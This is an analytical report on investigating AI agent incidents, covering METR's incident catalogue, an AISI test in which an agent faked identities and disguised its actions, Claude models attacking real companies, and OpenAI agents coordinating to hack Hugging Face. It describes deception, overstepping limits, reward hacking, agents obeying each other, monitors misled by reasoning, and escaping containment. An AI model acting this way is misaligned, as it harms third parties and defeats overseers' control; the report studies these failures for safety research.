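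The o3 results come from a single training run and mostly from short programming tasks, and they don't describe the o3 that OpenAI released. They are good evidence that the late version tracked the grader's wishes, but they don't fully establish why. The model might value the grader's approval for its own sake, or seek it to protect some other goal, for example by avoiding further changes to itself. Højmark and colleagues count both as reward-seeking.

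### Incidents outside staged tests

METR, which evaluates advanced AI models, has collected cases that nobody designed to provoke misbehaviour. Its *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 in which an agent took steps clearly against the user's intention. METR found 18 in its own tests of what models can do, picking the most interesting from more than 100 solutions that involved cheating. Another 24 came from public documents, including 21 from Anthropic's reports on its models, and METR believes most of these occurred in real use. Companies shared the other two anonymously.

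METR scores each incident on two scales. The first, overreach, is how far the agent knowingly went beyond its task, for example by breaking out of its restricted environment. The second, deception, covers the steps it took to avoid detection or hide what it had done, such as lying to the user. Each scale has four levels, based on how much oversight it would have taken to catch or stop the agent. At the highest level, the agent resists an active investigation or an effort to shut it down.

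Of the 44 incidents, 25 involved both overreach and deception, and in five the agent took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review. No agent effectively disabled a monitor or erased the evidence from its logs, so METR thinks routine monitoring could have caught all the incidents.

Secure AI Now's *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving* describes one of METR's cases, in which an agent accidentally saw the correct answer to a problem and then widened the margin of error on its estimate so that the result wouldn't look "implausibly tight". The agent appears to have changed its answer because of what a reader might conclude from it, which is hard to explain as a misreading or a general habit. Researchers could test this by running the agent again with no reader to convince.

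The catalogue can't show how common such behaviour is. METR selected the most striking cases, and Anthropic may dominate the public ones because it publishes more detail. METR also included only cases that were clearly against the user's intention, so the catalogue can't show how often misconduct is deliberate rather than mistaken. METR used Claude Opus 4.7 to rank the incidents within each level, although seven of them involved that model. METR compiled the list for a wider assessment, and its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) acknowledges that companies could withdraw without notice or redact what they had shared.

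The incidents are more informative about the agents' goals. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived or overreached to finish the task or appear to have finished it. METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent took egregious steps to gain long-term power. It also gave little weight to staged demonstrations of misalignment, a position close to that of Summerfield and colleagues.

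More serious incidents followed in the summer of 2026. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concerns OpenAI agents that spent several days hacking Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and coordinated on an unauthorised message board. METR's president, Chris Painter, discussed the case before a US Senate subcommittee in September (*Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*, 2026).

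### Fake identities in a security test

In July 2026, AISI, whose researchers had written the chimpanzee paper a year earlier, tested models' hacking skills. During the test, an agent running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 researched the maintainers of a real open-source program, created fake online identities and pressed one maintainer to approve malicious code. Stokel-Walker reports in *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* that when challenged, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code.

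*Honesty Is the Best Policy* defines deception as requiring that the listener end up with a false belief, so a failed attempt may not count. But a failed attempt is just as informative about the agent's aim as a successful one.

AISI found 19 actions outside the test's intended scope, in 10 of 122 runs across seven models. Mythos 5 accounted for 17. These figures partly answer the complaint about anecdotes, since they include the runs in which nothing went wrong. The complaint about leading conditions still has some force. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the institute deliberately gave the agents internet access and switched off some safety filters, and Stokel-Walker adds that some prompts were misconfigured. Even so, some agents exceeded their instructions when they could have completed the task as intended.

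Experts interpret the incident differently. "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks," Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute told Stokel-Walker. She thinks talk of an AI "going rogue" can hide the human decisions behind the incident. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, was more worried that agents from several developers keep choosing unauthorised routes when those routes look useful, even though the developers have strong commercial reasons to prevent it. According to The Decoder, AISI itself considers the deception an unintentional by-product of agents doing what they were told.

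Such a by-product can still be intentional on Ward and colleagues' account. If the agent created the identities to get its code approved, it intended to mislead the maintainer, even though the testers had given it the larger goal. Mitchell and AISI could then be right that the agent had no agenda of its own, and Hobbhahn could also be right that it was willing to deceive people to get a task done.

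Comparing the model to an actor is less reassuring here than in the blackmail study, because the maintainer was a real person, and an agent playing a part would have harmed them just as much. But none of this evidence shows that a model keeps one goal of its own across tasks. Højmark and colleagues come closest to showing this, and even they treat reward-seeking as a property of a model in a particular kind of setting.

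## Which experiments separate a mistaken model from a misaligned one?

Several of Anthropic's Claude models entered the systems of real companies during hacking exercises that should have had no connection to the internet. In July 2026, the company mostly blamed the set-up of the exercises. Its researchers then stopped copies of the models at chosen points in the record, changed what the copies could see, and checked whether they still attacked. In September, the company called the models' behaviour misaligned.

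### What the models did

Each exercise asked a model to retrieve secret data from a fictional company's machine. Irregular, an outside firm that builds such tests, supplied the environments. Anthropic told the models that they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left a connection open, and the instructions set no limits on where to search. The models also ran without the safeguards that block hacking in released products, which is normal when the aim is to measure skill. The runs lasted 10 to 34 hours.

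| Model | What it reached | How the run ended |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published malicious software in a public library, then entered a security company's database | Time ran out while it was preparing more |
| Internal research model | Entered the system of an unrelated company after its own target went offline | It recognised a real company and stopped |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | Attacked a real company with almost the same name as the fictional one, and took user records | The company's system stopped responding |
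| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Entered an outsider's machine and read one person's personal information | It used up its allowance of text |

The library removed Mythos 5's software within an hour, but 15 outside machines had already installed it. Anthropic believes all 15 belonged to security companies that install new software to inspect it. Anthropic found the Opus 4.6 incident last, and a search of about 481 million records found no others as serious.

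### From operational failure to misalignment

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) came out on 30 July, before the company knew of the Opus 4.6 case. It judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". The harness is the software that runs the model in an exercise. The models had been given a false account of their surroundings, and since good exercises contain realistic details, they could reasonably have mistaken real machines for part of the exercise. None had pursued a goal of its own. The newest of the three, the internal research model, also stopped by itself when it realised that its target was real.

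A month later, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) blamed both poor operational security and two alignment problems, but left open whether the models had knowingly disregarded signs that they were on the real internet. On 9 September, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) classified the behaviour as two kinds of misalignment, biased reasoning and recklessness. In biased reasoning, a model interprets evidence selectively to justify its actions. Recklessness is a tendency to keep working at a task even when this could do harm. The company regretted its earlier strong claims about Claude's beliefs, which it had based on what Claude said it believed. It still thought that properly isolating the exercises would have prevented the incidents.

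Google DeepMind's test for misalignment is whether the system acted knowingly, and *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, an article on how to investigate such cases, uses the same test. But biased reasoning and recklessness fall somewhere between knowing misalignment and an honest mistake. A model might sincerely believe that it was in a simulation, but only because it had interpreted every clue in the way that let it continue. Or it might be unsure whether it was in a simulation and go ahead anyway.

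### Reading the chain of thought

Mythos 5 considered that it might be doing real harm. Early in the run it wrote that one obstacle seemed like "the REAL internet", and that publishing its software there would be a real attack and "NOT okay". One step later it decided that it was in a simulation, partly because the systems gave the year as 2026. It never seriously reconsidered. When the security companies' scanners installed its software, it took the scanners for scripted characters in the exercise.

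At face value this is a record of a mistake, which is roughly how Anthropic read it in July, but a model that decided it was in a simulation because that was convenient would leave much the same record. Some of what the actual model did is also hard to explain as a careful mistake. It looked for cryptocurrency to pay for something it needed, which is an unlikely part of a hacking exercise, and it never systematically tested whether the internet it had reached was real.

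The written reasoning also misled Anthropic's monitor, a language model that reviews records after the event. When the researchers ran it on the incidents, it flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because it concluded from the reasoning that the environment was simulated and the activity therefore permitted. When it saw only the actions and their results, it flagged about 50%. But removing the reasoning isn't a general solution. The same monitor caught the internal research model's break-in only because that model had written down the harm it was causing.

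### Could the model read the evidence?

If Mythos 5 couldn't tell a real system from a fake one, its error was a capability failure. To test this, Anthropic showed fresh copies of the model the outputs it had received during the incident, one at a time, and asked whether each came from a real or a simulated system. The copies judged 79% of them real. In the original run, the model's reasoning had clearly treated only three outputs, about 1%, as signs of the real internet. It had described 72% as part of the simulation and had not addressed the question for the other 27%.

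The comparison is a little unfair to the original model. Nobody had asked it the question each time, and it had been told that it had no internet access, which is a good reason to read an ambiguous sign differently. If a model starts out 99% sure it is in a simulation and then sees something ten times as likely on the real internet as in a simulation, it should raise the chance that the internet is real from 1% to about 9%, so "simulation" is still the sensible answer. But a second independent sign of the same strength should raise it to 50%, and a third to 91%. The instructions are therefore a much better excuse for the first few misreadings than for the rest. The main remaining defence is that the signs weren't independent, since a very thorough replica of the internet would produce all of them.

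The internal research model settled on exactly this theory after writing about 50,000 tokens on the question and running tests. Fresh copies judged 66% of its evidence real, while the original had judged 31% real. When the researchers replayed this part of the record, the model reached the same wrong conclusion 75% of the time.

Both models seem to have had the basic skill. Something in the long record may have biased them, or they may reason worse when they have a lot to keep track of.

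### Asking the model partway through

The researchers also paused the Mythos 5 record at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Soon after it committed to publishing its software, the model acknowledged this in as many as 88% of its answers. That share fell to about 15% by around the 250th action and was close to zero when the software was published. It should have risen, because the model had been collecting evidence the whole time that it was on the real internet.

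The answers also depended on who would supposedly read them. Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm in 13% of answers to an ordinary question, but in 27% when the question described the answer as a private note that the operators wouldn't see. Of the results from the follow-up questions, this comes closest to evidence of concealment, though Anthropic doesn't consider the effect large.

When the model admitted some risk, the researchers asked why it was continuing. In 56% of these exchanges, it withdrew the admission and insisted that everything was simulated. It stopped or limited what it was doing in only 7%. In one exchange, it had put the chance that its target was real at 5%, then called this "a lazy hedge" and lowered it to 1 or 2%.

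Anthropic points out that two contradictory answers can't both be honest reports of a belief. But the model may not have had one settled belief to report, because, as *If we had a misalignment warning shot* warns, a model can represent a thought at one point in its text and not at another. The replies also depended on the wording of the question, and "What's going on?" often got a different reply from "Are you connected to the real internet?" Follow-up questions are therefore better for showing that a model's account is unstable than for finding out which account is true.

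### Changing the evidence

Changing a belief is a more direct way to test whether it caused an action. If Mythos 5 attacked because it thought the target was fake, it should attack less when the target looks real.

The researchers went back to just before the model committed to its plan, edited the latest output to make the target system look more real or more fake, and ran the model for five more turns. Without the edit, the model's reasoning included the possibility that the target was real in about 11% of replays. With signs of a real target, this rose to 88%. The model acted outside the exercise in near 45% of replays either way. In one replay, the model's output described the target as either real or very completely simulated, and added "proceeding regardless".

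A plain statement worked much better. When the researchers inserted a line saying that the connection led to a live machine on the public internet, not a replica, the model never published the software by its original route. In 22% of these replays, it looked for a simulated place to publish the software instead.

This second result counts against the worst interpretation, in which Mythos 5 knew all along that its target was real. If it had known, it would have learned nothing new from the line, so it is odd that it stopped. It could have stopped because the line took away its excuse, but the simplest account of both results is that the model was unsure and went ahead anyway. That may not be enough for misalignment under the strict test of knowledge, but it fits what Anthropic means by recklessness, and it is why "it believed it was in a simulation" is no longer an adequate defence.

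The replays are limited because they start partway through, with the model's earlier steps already in the record. The model may continue a bad course mainly because those steps began it. For the same reason, the replays can't show what Mythos 5 would have done if Anthropic had never told it that it had no internet access.

### Changing the permission

To test this influence of earlier steps directly, Anthropic's researchers inserted a user message near points where Mythos 5 took harmful actions. The message said that only the systems named in the task were in scope.

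| Turns between the reminder and the action | Replays in which the model stopped |
|---|---|
| 0 | 90% |
| 1 | 55% |
| 2 | 45% |
| 3 | 40% |
| No reminder | 0% |

So the model understood the limit and usually obeyed it when it was the last thing in the record, but often stopped obeying it after a few turns of its own activity. Anthropic calls this a "momentum effect" and saw the same pattern in the Opus 4.7 and internal research model incidents. The effect is difficult to classify because losing sight of an instruction seems like a lapse of attention, and so a capability failure, but a model that regularly drops limits in favour of its task also has a disposition that its developers don't want.

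With Opus 4.7, permission was the main issue from the start. The model wrote openly that it had found a real website with real users. When the researchers asked, it said in 89% of answers that the company was real and in 75% that it was authorised to access the system. It usually assumed the company had some arrangement with the organisers. The researchers then replayed the record with different clues added.

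| Added clue | Only read pages or data | Went further, for example by altering data |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48% | 21% |
| A record showing that the business was years old | 50% | 17% |
| A notice on the system that access was not permitted | 21% | 2% |
| A note from the operator prohibiting access | 0% | 0% |

More proof that the company was real made almost no difference to Opus 4.7's behavior, as one would expect if the model already believed it. Clues about what it was permitted to do changed its behavior a lot. The model therefore seems to have been mistaken about its permissions, and it corrected itself when told what they were.

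But the mistake was careless. The model's reasoning included doubts about who owned the system, or whether it had permission, in only 1.5% of replays. When the researchers asked who had authorised the attack, it answered every time that nobody had. A person who could have discovered the error by asking one obvious question would be partly to blame for it, and Anthropic likewise calls the behaviour reckless.

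### Offering a way out

One somewhat reassuring finding in the July verdict was that the internal research model stopped when it recognised a real company. But when Anthropic replayed the record from that point, the model backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of replays, so the original stop may have been luck.

How lucky that was depends on whether the replays are independent of each other. If every ten actions brought a fresh 5.5% chance of stopping, the model would stop within 200 actions about two times in three. If it tends to stick with its earlier decisions, it might carry on indefinitely. Anthropic doesn't know which is closer to the truth.

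The evidence affected this model's behavior. It never backed off when the researchers replaced the real company's name with an invented one, and it always backed off when they began its reasoning with a statement that the situation was real.

The most favourable result came when the researchers changed the instructions to let the model end the task without penalty, with a valid reason, if it thought a fault in the environment had made the task impossible. In replays that started when the model discovered that its target had gone offline, it gave up within four turns every time. In replays that started later, when it was debating whether the internet was real, it gave up within ten turns 40% of the time.

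If the model's goal had been to break into other people's systems, it would have had little reason to take the exit. It seems to have attacked them largely because it couldn't finish its task and had no approved way to stop. In another replay, the researchers showed it only unambiguous evidence that its surroundings were real. It never attacked, but it always looked for another target that might be simulated, so it was still trying to finish the task.

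The early version of Opus 4.6 gives an example of this from outside the laboratory's replays. After accidentally making its own target unreachable, it tried to abort the task, but a fault in Anthropic's software stopped it from doing so. It tried to abort seven more times during the run. Anthropic is less concerned about this incident than about the others, mainly because of these attempts, although it has studied this one in less depth.

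### Looking at the model's internal activity

All these methods infer what the model believes from its words or actions. Anthropic also tried to read the belief from the model's internal activity with two tools. A natural language autoencoder turns the activity at one point in the text into a short written description. The template lens measures how closely the activity resembles the activity that usually comes before a given word.

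Mythos 5's reasoning explicitly described its surroundings as simulated at 234 actions. At 44 of these (19%), the autoencoder's description contained a signal that the surroundings were real, although nothing in the nearby text suggested this. The template lens showed activity linked to words such as "perhaps" at 11.6% of positions in sentences that described a simulation, compared with 8.2% in matched sentences. Both results suggest that the model had unstated doubts about whether its surroundings were simulated.

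The autoencoder's descriptions are weak evidence, and Anthropic treats them that way. The autoencoder can confabulate, so an investigator who uses it to check whether a model is inventing things may be misled by the autoencoder's own inventions. Some descriptions said that the model was "building a justification for continuing", which sounds incriminating. But the model was writing an argument that its surroundings were simulated, and the description may have referred only to that. Such signals appeared in only 4% of the 2,430 answers in which Mythos 5 called its actions harmless.

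Anthropic says it trusts the chain of thought and follow-up answers most, because researchers have the most experience interpreting them. This ranking is slightly odd, since the July verdict came from trusting the chain of thought. Anthropic is also most confident in results that compare two conditions, because language models did much of the grading and a biased grader should affect both conditions about equally. By that standard, the edited replays deserve more weight than any single percentage.

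### Do other models behave the same way?

A few incidents aren't enough to tell how common a disposition is, so Anthropic built a simulated exercise that models could solve only by going outside the permitted scope. It then counted the runs in which a model did something severely harmful, such as faking an identity or breaking into an outsider's system. Mythos 5 did so in 82% of runs, Claude Mythos 5.1 in 33% and Claude Opus 5 in 31%.

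These rates are hard to interpret. Another model was running the exercise and trying to provoke bad behaviour, which probably made it more frequent. In every harmful run, the model's reasoning had correctly described at least part of the situation as fake. The exercise shows what models do when they think nothing is real. It is much less informative about the original mistake, which was taking the real internet for a simulation.

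In simulated coding tasks that couldn't be finished without testing the boundary of the model's closed environment, Mythos 5 tried to cross it in 59% of runs, Opus 5 in 15% and Mythos 5.1 in none. The older Sonnet 4.6 had the highest rate of the four, at 70%.

The researchers also put newer models into the original records, just before the harmful steps. In Mythos 5's record, Mythos 5 itself held back in about 23% of replays, Mythos 5.1 in about 85% and Opus 5 in all of them. But in the internal research model's record, Opus 5 almost never held back.

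The same doubt applies to the AISI test in which Mythos 5 created fake identities. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions in nine of its 43 runs. Anthropic and AISI agree that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model tested. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that they disagree about whether newer models behave better because of improved training or because they recognise that they are being evaluated. If newer models behave better because they recognise the evaluation, lower rates in a simulation are weak evidence that they will behave well on real systems.

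Anthropic also looked for the cause in training and found no single one. It had trained two versions of Mythos 5, one of which practised on tasks that were impossible for a legitimate reason and was rewarded only for accepting failure. The company released the other version, which its employees found more usable, and now considers that choice a mistake. In a later experiment, it took a copy of Mythos 5 from midway through training and trained it on a wider set of these impossible tasks. On a scale from 1 to 10, where 10 is the most biased, the copy's reasoning averaged about 2.8 and the released model's about 4.1. Because the tasks teach a model when to give up and not how to recognise the internet, this result supports the view that the bias is a disposition rather than a gap in knowledge.

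In another simulation, modelled on the OpenAI agents' attack on Hugging Face, none of Anthropic's released models attacked. A variant of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had deliberately trained on tasks with exploitable scoring attacked in 38% of runs.

Nearly all of this is Anthropic's account of its own models. The September verdict is more credible because it is the less flattering of the two, and the company has published the Mythos 5 record so that others can check its analysis. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR had already called for independent researchers to investigate or review the "motives" behind such incidents. Anthropic has agreed to give METR wide access for an initial eight weeks, but METR doesn't appear to have published its findings yet. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed a different document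 for METR, using only that document, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*.

### A general order of tests

*Model Incrimination*, the paper behind the article on warning shots, proposes that investigators read the chain of thought for possible explanations and then change the environment to test them. Nobody can look up a model's true motive, so investigators rely on independent experiments that support the same explanation.

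The Claude investigation suggests an order for making those changes. The table applies that order to the shop's agent, which refunded $400 for a $40 lamp after reading an email with hidden white text.

| Test | Question | If yes | If no |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the suspect input | Does the agent refund $40 without the white text? | The text caused the overpayment, so the agent has a vulnerability | The cause lies in the agent or its software |
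| Check the skill alone | Can a fresh copy find the lamp's price in the order? | Something in the situation overrides the skill | It is a capability failure |
| Vary belief | Does it refund $40 once a note states the lamp's price? | It was probably mistaken about the price | It overpays for some other reason |
| Vary permission | Does it refund $40 if the shop forbids paying more than the price? | It had misjudged or ignored what the shop allows | It disregards a clear limit, which suggests misalignment |
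| Offer an exit | Does it pass the case to a clerk when it can? | It overpaid partly because it had no other way to finish | It prefers paying to stopping |
| Repeat | Do most runs give the same result? | The result reflects a stable tendency | Chance plays a large part |

The order matters because the later tests are hard to interpret without the earlier ones. An agent that can't read an order table, for example, may keep overpaying after the shop sets a limit because it doesn't know it is over the limit. A "yes" to the permission test doesn't fully clear the agent. Mythos 5 usually obeyed a fresh reminder but often ignored one from three turns earlier, so the engineer should also vary how many turns pass between the limit and the payment.

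*If we had a misalignment warning shot* examines a milder case. The researchers asked Kimi K2 Thinking to make a small change to a program, but a checker blocked the change until the model fixed many older errors. In 13% of runs, the model bypassed the checker, against its instructions. It did this less often when there were fewer errors to fix, which is what one would expect if it was avoiding work. When the researchers described the situation as someone else's and asked what to do, it never recommended leaving the errors alone, so it hadn't misunderstood the task.

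The researchers then let Kimi choose how much of its work a reviewer would see. A model that knew it was cheating might have chosen the narrower review more often after taking the shortcut, but Kimi didn't. They concluded that Kimi was lazy and that they had no substantial evidence of misalignment. They were cautious about the second conclusion because Kimi might have recognised the test, misunderstood the choice or been unwilling to hide its work for some other reason. They recommend giving little weight to a failed prediction unless the same test has been shown to catch a misaligned model.

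Edits can also mislead by changing more than the investigator intended. A note that states the lamp's price may make the agent suspect a test, and a customer's email with the white text removed may look oddly short. Several different edits that give the same result are more convincing than one.

Detecting an uncommon behavior can take dozens of replays. The internal research model stopped by itself in 5.5% of replays. At that rate, an engineer who ran ten replays would have a 57% chance of never seeing it stop, and would need 53 for a 95% chance of seeing it stop at least once.

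## Can one incident belong to several classes?

In July 2026, about 700 OpenAI agents worked together to break into Hugging Face, passing each other discoveries and orders. For Hugging Face, this was an attack. OpenAI first called it a security incident and later called it misalignment, while also blaming gaps in its own safeguards. All these descriptions can be correct because they concern different parts of what happened.

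### Security incident, malfunction or rogue AI?

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a hacking test made up of 898 tasks. Each task names a software flaw that the agent has to use to retrieve a secret string called a flag. The agents were supposed to work alone and offline. Instead they used an internal service for installing software as a message board and a route to the internet, and broke into Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July.

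Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July. It reported the incident to the police before it knew that OpenAI's models were responsible, according to *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026). On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) announced its involvement under the heading "Security". The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a monitor of AI incidents. Its entry of the same day, *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (OECD, 2026), attributes the cyberattack to a "malfunction".

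In August, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributed the behaviour to four patterns of misalignment, along with weak safeguards. In September, its *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* explained that the company had first seen the break-in mainly as a security issue, but now understood that the models had resorted to misaligned strategies on hard tasks.

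OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has spoken of both security and misalignment. On a podcast, he called this incident "the first security incident that I have felt very viscerally", Forkast reports. He also told the journalist Alex Heath, whom Mowshowitz quotes, that OpenAI's unreleased models were showing "various degrees of misalignment". He was explaining why OpenAI was slowing its training, so that remark wasn't about this incident alone.

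Headline writers preferred "rogue". Alan Woodward, a visiting professor of cybersecurity at the University of Surrey, rejected the word in Stokel-Walker's *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack* (2026). In his view, the agent did what OpenAI asked, but by cheating. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research thought "rogue" was fair if it meant behaviour far outside what OpenAI intended, rather than that the model had malicious goals of its own. Samuel Hammond reserves the word for an AI that has escaped its servers and is acting to evade human control. Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* follows Hammond's usage and counts the July agents as misbehaving, not rogue.

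These three mostly disagree about the meaning of a word. But Woodward spoke the day after OpenAI's disclosure, and METR's later findings count against the claim that the agents did as they were asked. The agents were told to use only the flaw named in the task and warned that they would fail if they used another route.

### Why the agents kept going

The four patterns in OpenAI's August account are reward hacking, persistence on tasks that seemed impossible, unauthorised communication, and agents adopting goals from one another. The evidence for persistence is the easiest to quantify. Before the incident, 198 of the 898 tasks (22%) had never been answered correctly by any OpenAI model, yet those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as a solved one (0.93/198 compared with 0.07/700).

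Many of the unsolved tasks were probably impossible. ExploitGym estimates that 30–40% of its target programs can't be broken into through the named flaw. That is more than the 22% that OpenAI's models never solved, perhaps because OpenAI accepted a correct flag however the agent got it. An impossible task is a fault in the test, whatever the model's aims were.

An agent with an impossible task could also have stopped and reported that it was stuck. The internal research model that drove most of the activity rarely did this. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company had trained it to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents. Some of its training had also rewarded it for acting outside its permitted limits. In one exercise, an agent had to give a social media post a particular time, but the site had no way to set one. The agent took full control of the machine it was working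 on, changed the time and received its reward.

Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to generate the flag for any task, and could have passed by submitting it. But they had read the published paper on ExploitGym and believed that a scorer would check how they had obtained the flag. OpenAI's version of the test made no such check. METR thinks the agents attacked Hugging Face mostly to learn how this scorer worked, and less to steal answers. An automated reading of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time classified the main motive as learning about the scorer for about 60% of them, and as getting task solutions or other agents' records for about 30%. OpenAI's account puts more weight on the search for solutions.

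OpenAI found in August that the whole effort hadn't improved the models' scores, although Booth had reported in July that the stolen information helped them score higher. The agents didn't know how the scoring worked, which contributed to the break-in. If they had known, they might have submitted the flags they had generated. That would still have been reward hacking, but they would have had much less reason to break into Hugging Face.

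The agents knew that the break-in was not allowed. METR searched samples of 10 to 30 transcripts and found no agent that thought hacking Hugging Face was an intended part of its task. One agent noted that the attack was out of scope and then reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." The agents' behavior meets Google DeepMind's test of knowingly causing harm more clearly than the Claude incidents do, because Anthropic had told those models that they had no internet access. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% joined in. A few refused, and one called the attack "clearly unethical". None of the agents tried to alert a human.

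### How much did the safeguards matter?

The agents ran without most of the protections in OpenAI's released products. After the incident, OpenAI built a test to measure how often a model compromises outside infrastructure while working on ExploitGym. That rate can fall more than 100-fold when the model has a released product's instructions and scaffolding.

This is a very large effect, but it is hard to interpret. The experiments were preliminary, and OpenAI gives neither the rates nor the name of the model. The technical report attributes the result to ChatGPT's set-up in one place and to the set-up of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, in another. Both the instructions and the scaffolding changed, so we can't tell which helped. The result also doesn't show that the model was well aligned all along. A model that stays within bounds only when its instructions tell it to has a disposition its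 developers don't want, though they may be able to manage it.

A low rate can also be less reassuring when agents share what they find. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of them at once, and a single agent found the Hugging Face credentials and posted them for everyone. One per cent of the 700 attackers would still be seven agents. Seven might have achieved very little without the others, but we can't work that out from the rate for a single agent.

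Other gaps came from people's decisions rather than the model, so an account of the models' aims would leave them out. OpenAI used monitors to read agents' chains of thought elsewhere, but did not run them on these tests. The company estimates that its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. In late May, an internal team had seen an agent use a message board and get onto the internet. On 27 June, on-call staff traced a security alert to an ExploitGym run that was using the board, and advised that there was no need to stop the run.

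### One agent gives another permission

One agent planned to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems but paused. It reasoned that it should not harm real infrastructure, because its task covered only the test target. Another agent then wrote "GO" on the message board and set a six-minute deadline. The first agent took this as authorisation and went ahead.

The effect was much like that of a prompt injection, because the agent obeyed text from a source with no authority over it. But another of OpenAI's own agents had written the message, apparently to move a shared project along, and it wasn't trying to make OpenAI's system fail.

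Whether the "GO" message came from outside depends on what we count as the system. For the agent that received it, the message was an external fault. If the system is the whole group of agents, the message was an error spreading from one part to another, and there was no attack until the group reached Hugging Face.

OpenAI trains its models to work with other agents through an official tool, and believes the improvised communication grew out of this training. A researcher suggested to METR that the same training might explain why agents treated messages on the board as instructions. If so, a skill OpenAI wanted carried over to a setting where it did harm, which resembles goal misgeneralisation.

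Agents also obeyed each other's objections, so their deference prevented one harmful action as well as permitting another. One agent considered emailing the owner of a private dataset to ask for access, using an email account it had gained access to by hacking. It asked the board to approve or veto the idea. Another agent vetoed it as social engineering (manipulating people to get into a system), and the first agent dropped it.

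On 13 July, an agent admitted on the board that it had accidentally impersonated another agent and triggered an action. Agents then began to sign important messages cryptographically so readers could check who sent them. METR found 429 signed messages from at least 19 agents. One agent acted on a signed message without checking the signature. But even a valid signature shows only who gave an order, and no agent on the board had the right to authorise an attack on Hugging Face.

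### Three systems and three failures

Using the chain of faults and failures from the 2004 taxonomy, an investigator can describe the incident system by system, without choosing one class for all of it.

| System | What set off the failure | Weakness inside the system | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| A single agent | Another agent's "GO" | It treats messages from other agents as permission | It attacks a company outside its task |
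| OpenAI's containment of the test | Agents looking for a way to cheat | Flaws in the software service, and monitors that weren't running | Agents reach the internet |
| Hugging Face | OpenAI's agents breaking in | Flaws in how its servers handled datasets | It gives up credentials and private data |

Misalignment helps to explain the first two rows, and "attack" fits the third, though a little awkwardly. A malicious fault in the 2004 scheme requires a human who wanted it to happen, and nobody at OpenAI did. But the agents broke in deliberately, and Hugging Face had to shut them out as it would any other intruder, so it could reasonably call the event an attack before anyone knew the motive.

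Some critics think that "misaligned" is misleading as well as incomplete. Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026) argue in *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* that such words direct investigators towards the model's behaviour and away from the test's design and management's decisions. They warn that this could help the company defend itself.

OpenAI's technical report gives them some support. It describes the incident as misaligned behaviour in a "rare and unexpected confluence" of impossible tasks, persistence and messages between agents. But OpenAI had trained the main model for persistence and collaboration, and a team there had seen the message board in May, so parts of this confluence were more predictable than the phrase implies. However, OpenAI also admits in the report that it missed early signals and left its safeguards off. Calling the agents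 misaligned doesn't have to hide any of this, as long as nobody treats misalignment as the whole explanation.

### What METR could check

Much of the evidence about the agents' reasoning comes from two METR employees and a Redwood Research researcher who spent six days at OpenAI. They worked with about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files that some 1,200 agents had posted on the board. METR believes this covers the great majority of the relevant activity.

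OpenAI chose the dates the investigation covered, 26 June to 13 July, and could remove any non-public information from the report. METR says that, except where noted, nothing OpenAI removed was important to METR's conclusions. METR took no payment but used roughly $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. It also acknowledges that, while drafting the report and negotiating redactions, it kept in mind that the report might discourage other companies from inviting investigators in.

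METR couldn't question the main model because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident. OpenAI said that its own researchers could no longer use it either. METR therefore couldn't run the kind of replay that led Anthropic to change its verdict on Claude. For example, it couldn't label the "GO" as a message from an agent with no authority and see whether the recipient still obeyed.

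The transcripts were also far too long for three people to read, so METR delegated much of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol. This was the other model in the incident, and about 5% of the agents involved had run on it. METR caught its AI analysts making errors and adopting the viewpoint of the agents they were reading about, and it can't rule out that the analysts misled it. The transcripts weren't entirely reliable either, because in about 7% of them agents had faked the results of some of their own actions. All the fakes that METR found were small tests.

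The investigation independently supports the finding that agents knew they were out of bounds. It did not cover how the behaviour arose in training or whether the safeguards worked, so OpenAI is the only source for the findings that training had rewarded such behaviour and that the usual safeguards would have made it much rarer.

### When the hardware is faulty

A faulty chip can also be a cause, because it can flip some of the bits that store a model's connections and intermediate results. In an October 2026 study of hardware faults, random bit errors raised the rate of harmful actions in one model from 33.3% to 42.2%. One deliberately chosen fault raised the success rate of prompt injection from 31% to 43%.

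Random bit errors are natural faults, but an agent affected by them may do the same things as a misaligned one. But finding such an error in the shop's computer wouldn't establish that it caused a bad refund. At the rates in the study, random errors added 8.9 percentage points to the rate of harmful actions, only about a fifth of the 42.2% total. The model would probably have taken the other harmful actions without the errors.

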